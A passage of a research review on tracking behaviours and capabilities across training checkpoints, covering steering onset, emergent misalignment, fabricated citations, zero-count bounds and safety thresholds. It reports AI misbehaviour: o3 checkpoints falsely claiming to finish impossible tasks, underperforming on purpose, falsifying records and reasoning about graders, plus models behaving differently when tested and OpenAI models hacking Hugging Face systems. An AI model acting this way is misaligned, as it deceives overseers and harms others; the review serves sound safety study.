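Li and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the difference. They varied how many of 64 multiplication problems accepted the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because the other problems penalised the same answer. When one wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share averaged 16% after training at a low learning rate, though five of the ten runs ended below the starting level. At a learning rate three times as high, the share rose by an average of 60 percentage points.

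Zhang may have found no growth because the faults in MBPP's tests are specific to individual tasks. Li and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and have not tested it on real language models. It also doesn't fit perfectly, since their experiments suggest the share should fall for such faults, but in Zhang's runs it mostly stayed level.

### When a readable property becomes steerable

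In the second study, *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) used slopes to look for a change inside the model. A probe's weights define a direction in the model's activations. Researchers can add this direction to the activations and see whether the model's answers change, which is called steering. Xun asked when in training a property that a probe can read can also be used to steer the output, and whether the timing depends on model size.

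The study covered six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. With four families of tasks, this gave 192 combinations, which Xun calls units. The preregistration set out two tests of the idea that controllability has a single onset:

- **Size:** fit a line to the onset step against the logarithm of the number of parameters, to see whether larger models reach the onset earlier or later.
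- **Time:** for each model size, fit a line to a "milestone index" against the logarithm of the training step. If the 95% interval for the slope is entirely below zero, the result is "fork A". If it is entirely above zero, the result is "fork C". Otherwise it is indeterminate. The majority among the six sizes decides the overall verdict.

The paper gives no formula for the milestone index, so it is hard to say what fork A or fork C implies about what the models learned.

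Both tests were indeterminate. In the size test, the slope was +0.24 for each tenfold increase in parameters, with an interval from −0.60 to +0.87. In the time test, the models with 410 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters gave fork A, a falling slope, and the models with 160 million, 1 billion and 12 billion were indeterminate. No model had a clearly rising slope.

One of the three fork A results was very narrow. The upper end of the interval for the 2.8-billion-parameter model was −0.0000000000058, which is so close to zero that it may be a rounding error. Counting that model as indeterminate would change the split to two against four but not the overall verdict. One more model with a clearly negative slope would have changed the verdict to fork A.

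Xun also reports that 66 of 191 units, or 35%, developed backwards, meaning that their progress on the milestones correlated negatively with training time. About half would do so if progress were unrelated to training time, which suggests that development tended to go forwards but was far from steady. However, each correlation requires scores from several checkpoints, and six models with four task families give only 24 learning curves. The paper doesn't explain how it obtained 191 correlations, so the 35% figure is weak evidence.

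### Three measures combined in one slope

Xun attributes the lack of a verdict to combining three things that develop at different times. Two of them are measured by the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How well a probe reads the property from the activations | At least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 |
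| How well the model's own output score separates the answers | Rose from 0.52 to 0.91 in the largest model |
| Whether steering changes the answer more than random directions do | No clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint |

The probe had reached its ceiling by the first checkpoint, so its slope was bound to be close to zero, and its onset could be dated only to some point at or before that checkpoint. Pythia has earlier checkpoints that could have been used to look for the onset. The output score rose over much of training, and steering hardly worked at any point. Four of the five clear steering effects went in the wrong direction, all within the first 2,000 steps. Chance alone would produce about two clear effects among 48.

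The explanation is plausible, because one line cannot describe three such different histories. But Xun acknowledges that a lack of data could also have produced the verdict, since the size test had only six points. Its interval is so wide that the onset could move substantially earlier or later in larger models. Xun nevertheless writes in places that the hypotheses failed, which is a stronger claim than "indeterminate".

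The steering results need the same caution. The largest effect of steering in the study was 0.016 on the answer score, while the typical effect of a random direction was 0.029 and 0.033 at the two largest model sizes. Small steering effects in those models could easily have gone undetected, so the results do not establish that steering had no effect. A repetition on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction. Under the preregistration, a repetition with fewer than three model sizes could count only as "weak" support, and Xun followed this rule.

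The study also found that faulty checkpoint files could produce a false slope of zero. A widely used copy of the Pythia-2.8B checkpoints contained identical files labelled as different training steps, so a learning curve based on them would have been flat over that stretch, whatever the model had learned. Xun discovered this by checking whether the contents of every checkpoint differed, and used an intact copy instead.

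### What a decision rule should name in advance

Zhang's growth rule distinguishes growth from no growth but has no separate outcome for data that are too noisy to tell. Without the power calculation, a very imprecise slope would count as a refutation. Xun's rule has an outcome for unclear data but none for the absence of change, so the verdict would be indeterminate even if a slope were measured very precisely as zero.

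A rule can cover all three outcomes if researchers first decide how much growth would matter, then compare the confidence interval with both zero and that amount.

| Position of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely above zero | Growth |
| Includes zero, and entirely below the margin | No growth large enough to matter |
| Includes both zero and the margin | No verdict |

If the whole interval lies between zero and the margin, growth is real but too small to matter.

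Suppose the smallest rise that would matter is four points over 800 steps, or 0.5 points per 100 steps. The DeepSeek interval ends at +0.31, below this margin, so we could conclude that any growth was too small to matter. The Llama interval ends at +0.75, so we could draw no conclusion. These results match Zhang's own conclusions. But if a rise of two points would matter, the margin would be 0.25, and we could draw no conclusion for either family. Researchers should therefore choose the margin before they see the intervals, based on how much harm a given amount of growth would do. Zhang did this for the comparison on new tasks, where the margin of 1.5 points made it possible to treat a small gap as evidence.

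Other preregistrations handle null results differently. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of whether small code models can learn to repair their own errors, committed to describing a non-significant result in the predicted direction as "failed to confirm" and never as "refuted". It separately stated the condition that would count as falsifying the proposed mechanism. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) counted a null result as evidence only if the study had adequate power.

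The data must also be able to satisfy a preregistered rule. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) required a p-value below 0.05 from a test on five pairs of results, but with five pairs this test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so the researchers preregistered larger samples. Zhang had a similar problem. The method for labelling wrong programs had to pass a check before the main experiment could begin. It failed, and the figures in the signed plan showed that its chance of passing had been only about 1%. Zhang then required a published calculation for every new check, showing that a sound method would pass at least 80% of the time.

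## Misaligned behaviour tracked through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhang found that rewarded mistakes were common from the first steps of training. Other kinds of misconduct raise the same question of whether training creates a behaviour or makes an existing one more frequent. Three studies from 2026 tracked unwanted behaviour through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. One reports that hallucination appeared before malice. Another reports that models reasoned more and more about being tested as training went on. The third reports a steep rise in fabricated citations and tests whether the rise was steeper for some questions than for others.

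### Hallucination before malice

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) asked whether different kinds of bad behaviour appear at different times in their ICLR workshop paper, *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on medical and mathematical examples. They did six runs, using a clean, a mildly misaligned and a strongly misaligned dataset for each subject.

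The researchers tested the model every two steps, at 210 to 281 checkpoints per run. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for "evil" (seeking to harm or manipulate). With clean data, scores stayed near zero. The other runs gave these results:

| | Medical | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | rises from step 2, peaks at about 95 | rises above 60 |
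| Reported onset of evil | steps 14 to 16 | steps 160 to 186 |
| Peak evil score | about 40 | below 0.75 |
| Reported lead of hallucination | 18 to 22 checkpoints | none |

The reported lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints doesn't fit the other figures. The gap between step 2 and steps 14–16 is 12 to 14 steps, or 6 to 7 checkpoints. The reported lead would be 36 to 44 steps, so the evil score would have started rising at step 38 or later, but by step 20 it had already reached 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong one. Hallucination probably did rise first in the medical runs, but by less than reported.

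The workshop presentation gives onset steps but no numerical rule for determining them. It reports an onset in mathematics even though the evil score there never reached 0.75 out of 100. With an absolute threshold of 1 point, neither mathematics run would have an onset. This matches the abstract of *Emergent Misalignment*, which describes hallucination in mathematics as rising without malicious behaviour.

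### Whether the order depends on the threshold

In the medical runs, a low absolute threshold of a few points would put hallucination first, because it was rising before evil had left zero. A threshold of 30 would probably give the same order. Evil had passed 30 by step 20 in both runs, and hallucination probably passed it sooner because it spiked so early, but Park and colleagues don't report when it did. At a threshold of 60, hallucination comes first only because evil never reaches that level and so never counts as emerging.

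A relative threshold is the hardest test of whether hallucination emerges before evil. Half of each behaviour's own peak is about 47 for hallucination and 20 for evil. Evil would cross its threshold between steps 14 and 20, so hallucination would have to climb more than twice as far by then to emerge first. The two scales also measure different things, and 30 points of hallucination is not necessarily as serious as 30 points of evil.

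Park and colleagues propose using hallucination as an early warning that would leave time to stop training or change the data. Hallucination rose in all four of their runs on misaligned data, but malice followed in only two. The lead of 12 to 14 steps is also only 2% or 3% of a run. They did not test any intervention, and with one run per dataset, they could not measure how much the lead varies between seeds.

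*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports an order, but measures it against the share of incorrect code in the training data. Insecure code exceeded its baseline at a slightly smaller share than broader misalignment did, which doesn't establish that it would appear earlier within one run. The paper also found that misalignment took far fewer steps to appear in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. A step in one method is not equivalent to a step in the other, so this comparison has the same weakness as comparing updates with tokens.

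Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment has a dependable onset. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the behaviour depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Neither the size of parameter updates nor the similarity of the parameters between checkpoints reliably changed when the behaviour did.

### Reasoning about tests during reinforcement learning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search this text for signs that the model is treating the situation as a possible test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how somebody might score or monitor the model when the scenario itself does not mention scoring or monitoring. They studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities,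 before any safety training.

The share of samples in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests over this stretch, but stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability. Metagaming, the broader category, increased on both kinds of test. OpenAI reports in its post that newer models showed increases too, but gives no rates for them.

The later stages of training had very different effects from one test to another.

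| Test | Metagaming, late in this stretch | Metagaming, deployed o3 | Misaligned actions, same two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model falsely claim to have finished an impossible coding task? | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given |
| Does it answer badly on purpose when a high score would block its deployment? | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |
| Does it falsify records under pressure? | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |

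A single slope can't describe these results, because the average rate across the three tests would fall from 47% to 38% even though the rate in one test more than doubled.

### What a rise from 2% shows

The figures support the claim that a behaviour became more common in o3. They don't show when it first appeared, because it was already present at the first checkpoint. With an absolute threshold of 1%, the behaviour emerged before the measurements began. With a threshold of 10% it emerged during them, and with 25% it never did. The rise is 18.6 percentage points, or tenfold, whichever threshold is used.

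The automated judge could have wrongly flagged one sample in fifty, in which case the initial 2% is an error and the true starting rate is zero. A constant error of that size could not produce the later rise. The zeros on engineering tests suggest that the judge doesn't flag text at random, but those tests contain few of the moral dilemmas that might cause false flags.

A behaviour can also become more frequent without the model gaining a new ability. When researchers showed the model transcripts and asked whether they came from tests or real use, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model's propensity to mention testing had changed, rather than its ability to recognise a test.

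In the record-falsification test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the model was not mentioning tests more simply because it wrote more. Incentives also had an effect. In the test of deliberate underperformance, remarks about being evaluated increased when a high score would block deployment, but not when a low score would.

The model's vocabulary changed during training, and it increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whoever might be grading it. A search for a fixed list of words could therefore show an upward or downward slope that came only from the change in wording. The drop to 2.7% in the table is also ambiguous, since the model may have stopped reasoning about graders or may have stopped writing that reasoning down. A follow-up paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark,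 Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), instils contrasting beliefs in models to measure how far they seek reward.

Whether a behaviour appears to rise or fall can depend on which part of training is measured. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, a 2026 study of an open model, tested checkpoints from every stage on the same 444 safety prompts, with eight answers per prompt. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the readable chains of reasoning mentioned a possible test. The rate was much higher throughout supervised fine-tuning, and 21% of a sample of the training answers used in that stage contained such remarks. The rate fell sharply after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then grew about 1.5-fold during reinforcement learning.

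An evaluator who began measuring at the last of these stages would report that awareness of tests was growing, while one who compared the end of supervised fine-tuning with the end of preference training would report that it was falling. The fall also lacks a good explanation. A commenter on the study pointed out that the preferred answers mentioned tests more often than the rejected ones (8% against 1.6%), so preference training should, if anything, have raised the rate.

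### Fabricated citations and odds ratios

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi put 900 questions to 12 checkpoints from three model families, using four versions of the prompt. The checkpoints in each family were the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference training, and the final release. This produced 43,200 answers, of which 42,845 entered the main analysis. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one false citation.

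The questions called for well-known sources, obscure but real ones, or sources that don't exist. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on questions calling for obscure sources, where a model is unlikely to have memorised the source but could still please a reader by inventing one. The prediction concerns a difference between slopes, which the study expresses as odds ratios.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. An odds ratio compares two odds. The study fitted a line to the log-odds, with the stages numbered from 0 to 3:

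ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × stage

Each stage adds b to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^b. The estimate of b was 0.881, which gives an odds ratio of 2.41 per stage (95% interval 1.72 to 3.39).

An odds ratio of 2.41 multiplies the odds, not the probability, by 2.41, so its effect in percentage points depends on the starting rate.

| Stage | Rate if it starts at 5% | Rate if it starts at 50% |
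|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 85.3% |
| 3 | 42.4% | 93.3% |

The gains get larger in one column and smaller in the other, although the slope in log-odds is identical.

The study compared two kinds of question by dividing one odds ratio by the other, so a value of 1 would mean equal slopes. The result for obscure questions against well-known ones was 1.09 (interval 0.98 to 1.21). This interval includes 1, so the study did not detect the predicted difference. The result for unanswerable questions was 0.70 (0.64 to 0.77), a clearly shallower slope.

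The obscure-question result is weak evidence that the slopes are equal. With 12 checkpoints, the study had a 73% chance of detecting a difference of the size Naboulsi had registered, and less after correcting for testing several hypotheses. Three more checkpoints raised that chance to 83%. The ratio was then 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), which nearly rules out a steeper rise on obscure questions. The overall odds ratio fell to 1.92 per stage.

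A single slope also misrepresents when fabrication increased. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were 10.0 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 17.1 times after preference training and 17.0 times in the final release. Most of the rise happened during supervised fine-tuning, and a slope measured over only the last stage would be close to zero.

Much of that step may reflect how rarely base models cite anything. Only 5.3% of answers from the OLMo-2 base model contained a citation, so its fabrication rate could not have exceeded 5.3%. In the final release, 76.3% of answers contained one. The gap between base models and later versions also depended on the wording of the prompt. With a plain question, the estimated fabrication rate was 9% for base models and 34% for later versions, a gap of 25 points. When the prompt asked for citations, the rates were 0.8% and 74%,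 a gap of 73 points.

Naboulsi does not conclude that rewards caused the rise. Models that have learned to follow instructions would also produce more citations on request, and the study did not change the reward during training.

### How a ceiling can change an odds ratio

Naboulsi mentions a ceiling as a possible reason for the shallower slope on unanswerable questions, since fabrication on them starts high and has less room to grow. The design doesn't test this explanation. The log-odds scale already allows for a ceiling at 100%, as the table above shows, so a ceiling can flatten the slope in log-odds only if it lies below 100%.

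Suppose a fifth of answers contain no citation, so the fabrication rate can't exceed 80%. Among the other answers, suppose the fabrication rate starts at 5% for one kind of question and 50% for the other, and the odds of fabrication grow by a factor of 2.41 per stage for both.

| | Starts low | Starts high |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication among answers that can cite | 5% to 42.4% | 50% to 93.3% |
| Fabrication among all answers | 4% to 33.9% | 40% to 74.7% |
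| Apparent odds ratio per stage | 2.31 | 1.64 |

The ratio of the two slopes is 0.71, almost exactly the ratio the study found, even though the underlying slopes are equal. The assumption of 80% is realistic for the end of training, when between 76% and 84% of answers contained a citation. But that share was far lower in the base models, so a fixed ceiling is only a rough approximation. The models might equally have learned to decline some unanswerable questions.

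The same mechanism can hide a real difference in slope. Suppose a third kind of question starts at 20% among answers that can cite, and its odds grow by a factor of 3.05 per stage. With the 80% ceiling, its apparent odds ratio is 2.31, the same as for the questions that start low, so a researcher would report equal slopes. A ceiling is less likely to explain the result for obscure questions, because their estimated rate rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, which is still some way below any such limit.

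A researcher could test for a ceiling by analysing separately how often an answer contains a citation and how often a citation is false. Labelling errors can also keep a measured rate below 100%. The automated pipeline caught 78% of the 73 citations that Naboulsi had marked as false by hand.

### Behaviours that never appear in the sample

A rate of zero at every checkpoint looks like the clearest result a study could have, but its meaning depends on the number of answers tested. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of answers, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

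p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients and seen no complications.

OpenAI reports that reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. These rates from real use help estimate how many answers a test may need. The last column below uses the ChatGPT rate.

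| Answers tested, with no cases | 95% upper bound | Chance of missing a behaviour with a rate of 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5% |

The rule assumes independent answers, but repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent. In the OLMo study, most of the benchmarks had 100 prompts with eight answers each, and those 800 answers carried about as much information as 200 independent ones. If none of the answers showed the behaviour, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.5% instead of 0.4%.

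Repeating a test helps even less if the behaviour depends on the scenario. In a discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen described a set of about 100 test variants in which the model reasoned extensively about graders in just one, a request for a realistic phishing email. An evaluator who picked 20 of those variants at random would miss that one 80% of the time. If they missed it and ran each of the 20 variants 50 times, the 1,000 answers would give an apparent upper bound of 0.3%, below the true rate of 1% across the variants.

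Pooling results across checkpoints can hide a late rise in misaligned behaviour. Suppose a team tests 100 answers at each of 20 checkpoints and finds no cases. Pooling all 2,000 answers gives an upper bound of 0.15%, but only for the average rate over the run. For the final checkpoint alone, the upper bound is still 3%. If the rate had risen from zero to 2% at the final checkpoint, the team would have had a 13% chance of seeing no cases there.

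Tracking many behaviours at once also weakens the guarantee, a problem that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses. When none of 20 behaviours has been seen, a simple correction raises the bound on each from 3/n to about 6/n so that all 20 bounds hold together with 95% confidence.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose a test of 520 prompts produces no harmful answers. That result is about 14 times as likely under a harm rate of 0.5% as under 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely under 0.05% as under 0.1%. In the second case, the test provides almost no evidence about which rate is correct.

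Evaluators can address this by using more prompts or better ones. Kaur gives the example of a method that would draw out harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. A method that succeeded equally often with both wouldn't help the evaluator tell them apart, however high its success rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that even a successful search is limited, because finding one prompt that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure happens.

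These bounds apply only to the test conditions. The OLMo study cites earlier work in which models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often when their reasoning mentioned that they might be being tested. A harmful behaviour could therefore be absent from thousands of test answers and still occur in ordinary use.

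## Level and slope in benchmark selection and safety rules

When developers choose tests to run during training, they often consider slope and prefer tests on which scores rise steadily. Companies also set safety rules for which results would make them pause a run or add safeguards, and most of these rules depend on level, meaning how capable the model already is.

### Choosing tests that rise steadily

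Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes how the company chose benchmark tasks for comparing training data in nine languages. Its researchers trained 49 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, using 30 billion tokens for each language's datasets. They tried 185 tasks at regular checkpoints, judged them by four criteria, and kept 96, which they named FineTasks.

| Criterion | How the researchers measured it | Type |
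|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Rank correlation between training step and score, averaging at least 0.5 across runs | Slope |
| Low noise | Average final score divided by the typical variation between random seeds, ideally above 20 | Level, relative to noise |
| Above chance | Best score of any model minus the score from guessing | Level |
| Stable ranking | Agreement between the rankings of models at successive checkpoints, after 15 billion tokens | Comparison between models |

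The first criterion measures the direction of change but not its size. A score that rises from 30% to 31% without ever falling has a correlation of 1, the same as a score that rises without falling from 30% to 90%.

This criterion also tends to exclude tasks whose scores rise abruptly early or late in the run. Suppose a score is flat except for one jump after a fraction p of the run, with a little random noise throughout. The noise puts the checkpoints on each side of the jump in random order, so the expected correlation is about 3p(1 − p). That is 0.75 for a jump halfway through but only 0.27 for a jump after a tenth of the run. The correlation reaches 0.5 only if the jump comes between 21% and 79% of the way through. In a run of 30 billion tokens, a task would probably fail if the models learned it abruptly in the first or last 6 billion.

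Hugging Face deliberately left out skills that develop late. The researchers acknowledge that scores on harder tasks, especially in mathematics, stay at chance for a long time. They consider such tasks useful but unsuitable for short runs. If a score doesn't improve during the run, they can't be sure it ever will.

The noise criterion cannot replace the comparison with chance. If every model guesses on a four-option test, the average score is 25%. If scores vary by one percentage point between seeds, the ratio of the average to the variation is 25, which is above the cutoff.

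These criteria make sense for choosing training data, but they would bias a study of emergence because they select tasks on which models improve gradually during a short run. A researcher who used these tasks to test whether capabilities emerge gradually would get an answer that partly reflected how the tasks were chosen.

### Choosing tests that separate models

*Signal and Noise*, from the Allen Institute for AI, recommends tests that separate good models from poor ones and has no slope criterion. It defines signal as the largest gap between any two models' final scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last checkpoints, divided by their average. If models score between 40% and 50% with an average of 45%, the signal is 10/45, or 0.22. If one model's late scores average 45% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the noise is 0.02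 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 11.

The researchers checked whether this ratio identifies useful tests. They used models that an earlier project had trained on 25 datasets. For each test, they counted how often two datasets ranked in the same order with small models as with 1-billion-parameter models. Differences in the ratio explained 63% of the variation in this agreement from test to test.

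The best test depends on how capable the models are, as the ratios for three tests show.

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.77 | 23.94 | 17.81 | 8.20 |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 8.73 | 5.15 | 1.69 | 1.95 |
| Minerva MATH 500 (competition mathematics) | 0.91 | 4.45 | 4.44 | 4.30 |

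HellaSwag became less useful because the larger models had similar scores. Its signal fell from 0.180 to 0.028, while its noise fell only from 0.005 to 0.003. A developer using the smallest models to choose between the other two tests would keep SocialIQA and drop the mathematics test, although the mathematics test separates the largest models better. Each column uses a different group of publicly available models, which may explain some of the change.

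A different scoring rule can make a test useful even when small models fail it. The researchers tried bits per byte, which is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's probabilities, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This score improves as the correct answer becomes more likely, even if the model never produces it. On the full Minerva MATH test, exact-match scores from models with 150 million parameters ranked pairs of datasets in the same order as scores from 1-billion-parameter models 51% of the time, which is about chance. With bits per byte, the figure was 90%. Each comparison used the same scoring rule for both sizes, so the 90% doesn't show that a small model's probabilities predict how many problems a larger model will solve.

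### A mathematics test that reached its ceiling

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains its hardest problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

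The best score rose by an average of 6.6 points a month over those 14 months. The next model can add at most 2.4 points, so Tier 4 can no longer show meaningful improvement between models. The two scores also come from slightly different tests, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the result for version 2 of Tier 4.

Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a harder Epoch AI test for newer models, made up of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Like any harder test, this set measures a more demanding skill, so scores on it cannot simply extend the Tier 4 curve.

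Another option is to combine many tests. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's combined index, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The index still separates the models, but their order depends on the subject. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164.

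A score can also depend heavily on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning to solve unfamiliar puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. With the benchmark's standard software, it scored 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Under an absolute threshold of 80%, the capability would have emerged only with the adapter.

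### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Most safety thresholds are levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of dangerous capability. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

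On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal evaluations over the previous few days had shown large gains in cybersecurity and in coding as an agent. OpenAI also consulted experts, and reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. It published no scores, so outsiders could not tell how close Astra was to the threshold.

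OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

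The evidence about Astra was one of two reasons for these pauses. The other was an incident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face's systems, as Ghaffary recounts in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Astra was not involved in that incident. The two-week pause is therefore not a clear example of a capability threshold stopping a training run.

For Critical cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI let work on Astra continue where it met the new security requirements, but did not say in either announcement whether those requirements were the Critical standard. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. ASCII.jp reports that the company treated it as a Critical model and restricted requests that could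 lead to advanced attacks.

The published evidence doesn't show a slope for this capability. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and then could not rule out Critical for Astra. If Astra did cross the threshold, outsiders can't tell when during training it did so. Its later score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, doesn't show this either, because it shows only that the model had reached the test's ceiling.

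### Whether OpenAI has to test before training ends

OpenAI's rules allow tests during training but set no regular schedule for them. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with laws in California and the European Union. Under this framework, risk assessment "may take place" at any point in a model's life, including during development. OpenAI must run the full suite of automated capability tests before deployment.

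The framework also allows lighter tests "from time to time", for example when OpenAI releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. It doesn't require a test after a set number of training steps or amount of compute. For its most capable models, OpenAI must decide every six months whether to update its published risk report, but this deadline doesn't apply to testing checkpoints.

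Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will choose a checkpoint to assess during development if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. A slope measure could therefore affect when a test happens, even though the threshold is a level. OpenAI would need enough earlier results to make the forecast.

### A measure of pace at Anthropic

Some risks depend on how quickly AI development is speeding up. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

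Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" a task at AL4, where it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the company's acknowledgment that there is no standard method for such estimates and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

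The February and August figures imply a rise of slightly more than 4 points a month. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the earlier figure as 1% in March, which would make the rise 5 points a month. Both rates measure change between calendar dates, not between checkpoints of one training run. Anthropic had newer models by August, and its tools and working habits may also have changed, so the rise is not a learning curve for Claude.

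The slope also depends on which part of the scale Anthropic reports. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, so that share has little room to rise. No measured area had reached AL5. Growth is easiest to see in the AL4 share, which is between these extremes.

A larger share of AI-led work does not imply an equal gain in speed. If the 26% had taken no time and the rest had continued at its old pace, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI can also speed up the work that people still lead. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

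OpenAI's framework includes a threshold based directly on speed. A model can reach Critical for AI self-improvement by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up this pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and three months at that pace would already amount to 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The framework's leading indicator, an AI agent that does research better than humans, is a level.

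### Triggers based on level and triggers based on slope

The case for a level trigger is that harm depends on what a model can do. A model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous even if it stopped improving months ago. A slope trigger would miss that model because its learning curve is flat.

Level triggers can fail if a model becomes more capable after the test. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this can happen without further training of the base model. Users can use more computation for each answer, build better software around the model, or give it access to restricted data and equipment. In one example, a model with 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini after researchers found a better way to use extra computation. OpenAI's frameworks allow for this by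 treating the result of a single capability test as a lower bound.

A level trigger can also be set too high to catch an important change in the pace of progress. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluation organisation METR criticises an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A company that waited for full automation might respond only after progress had sped up.

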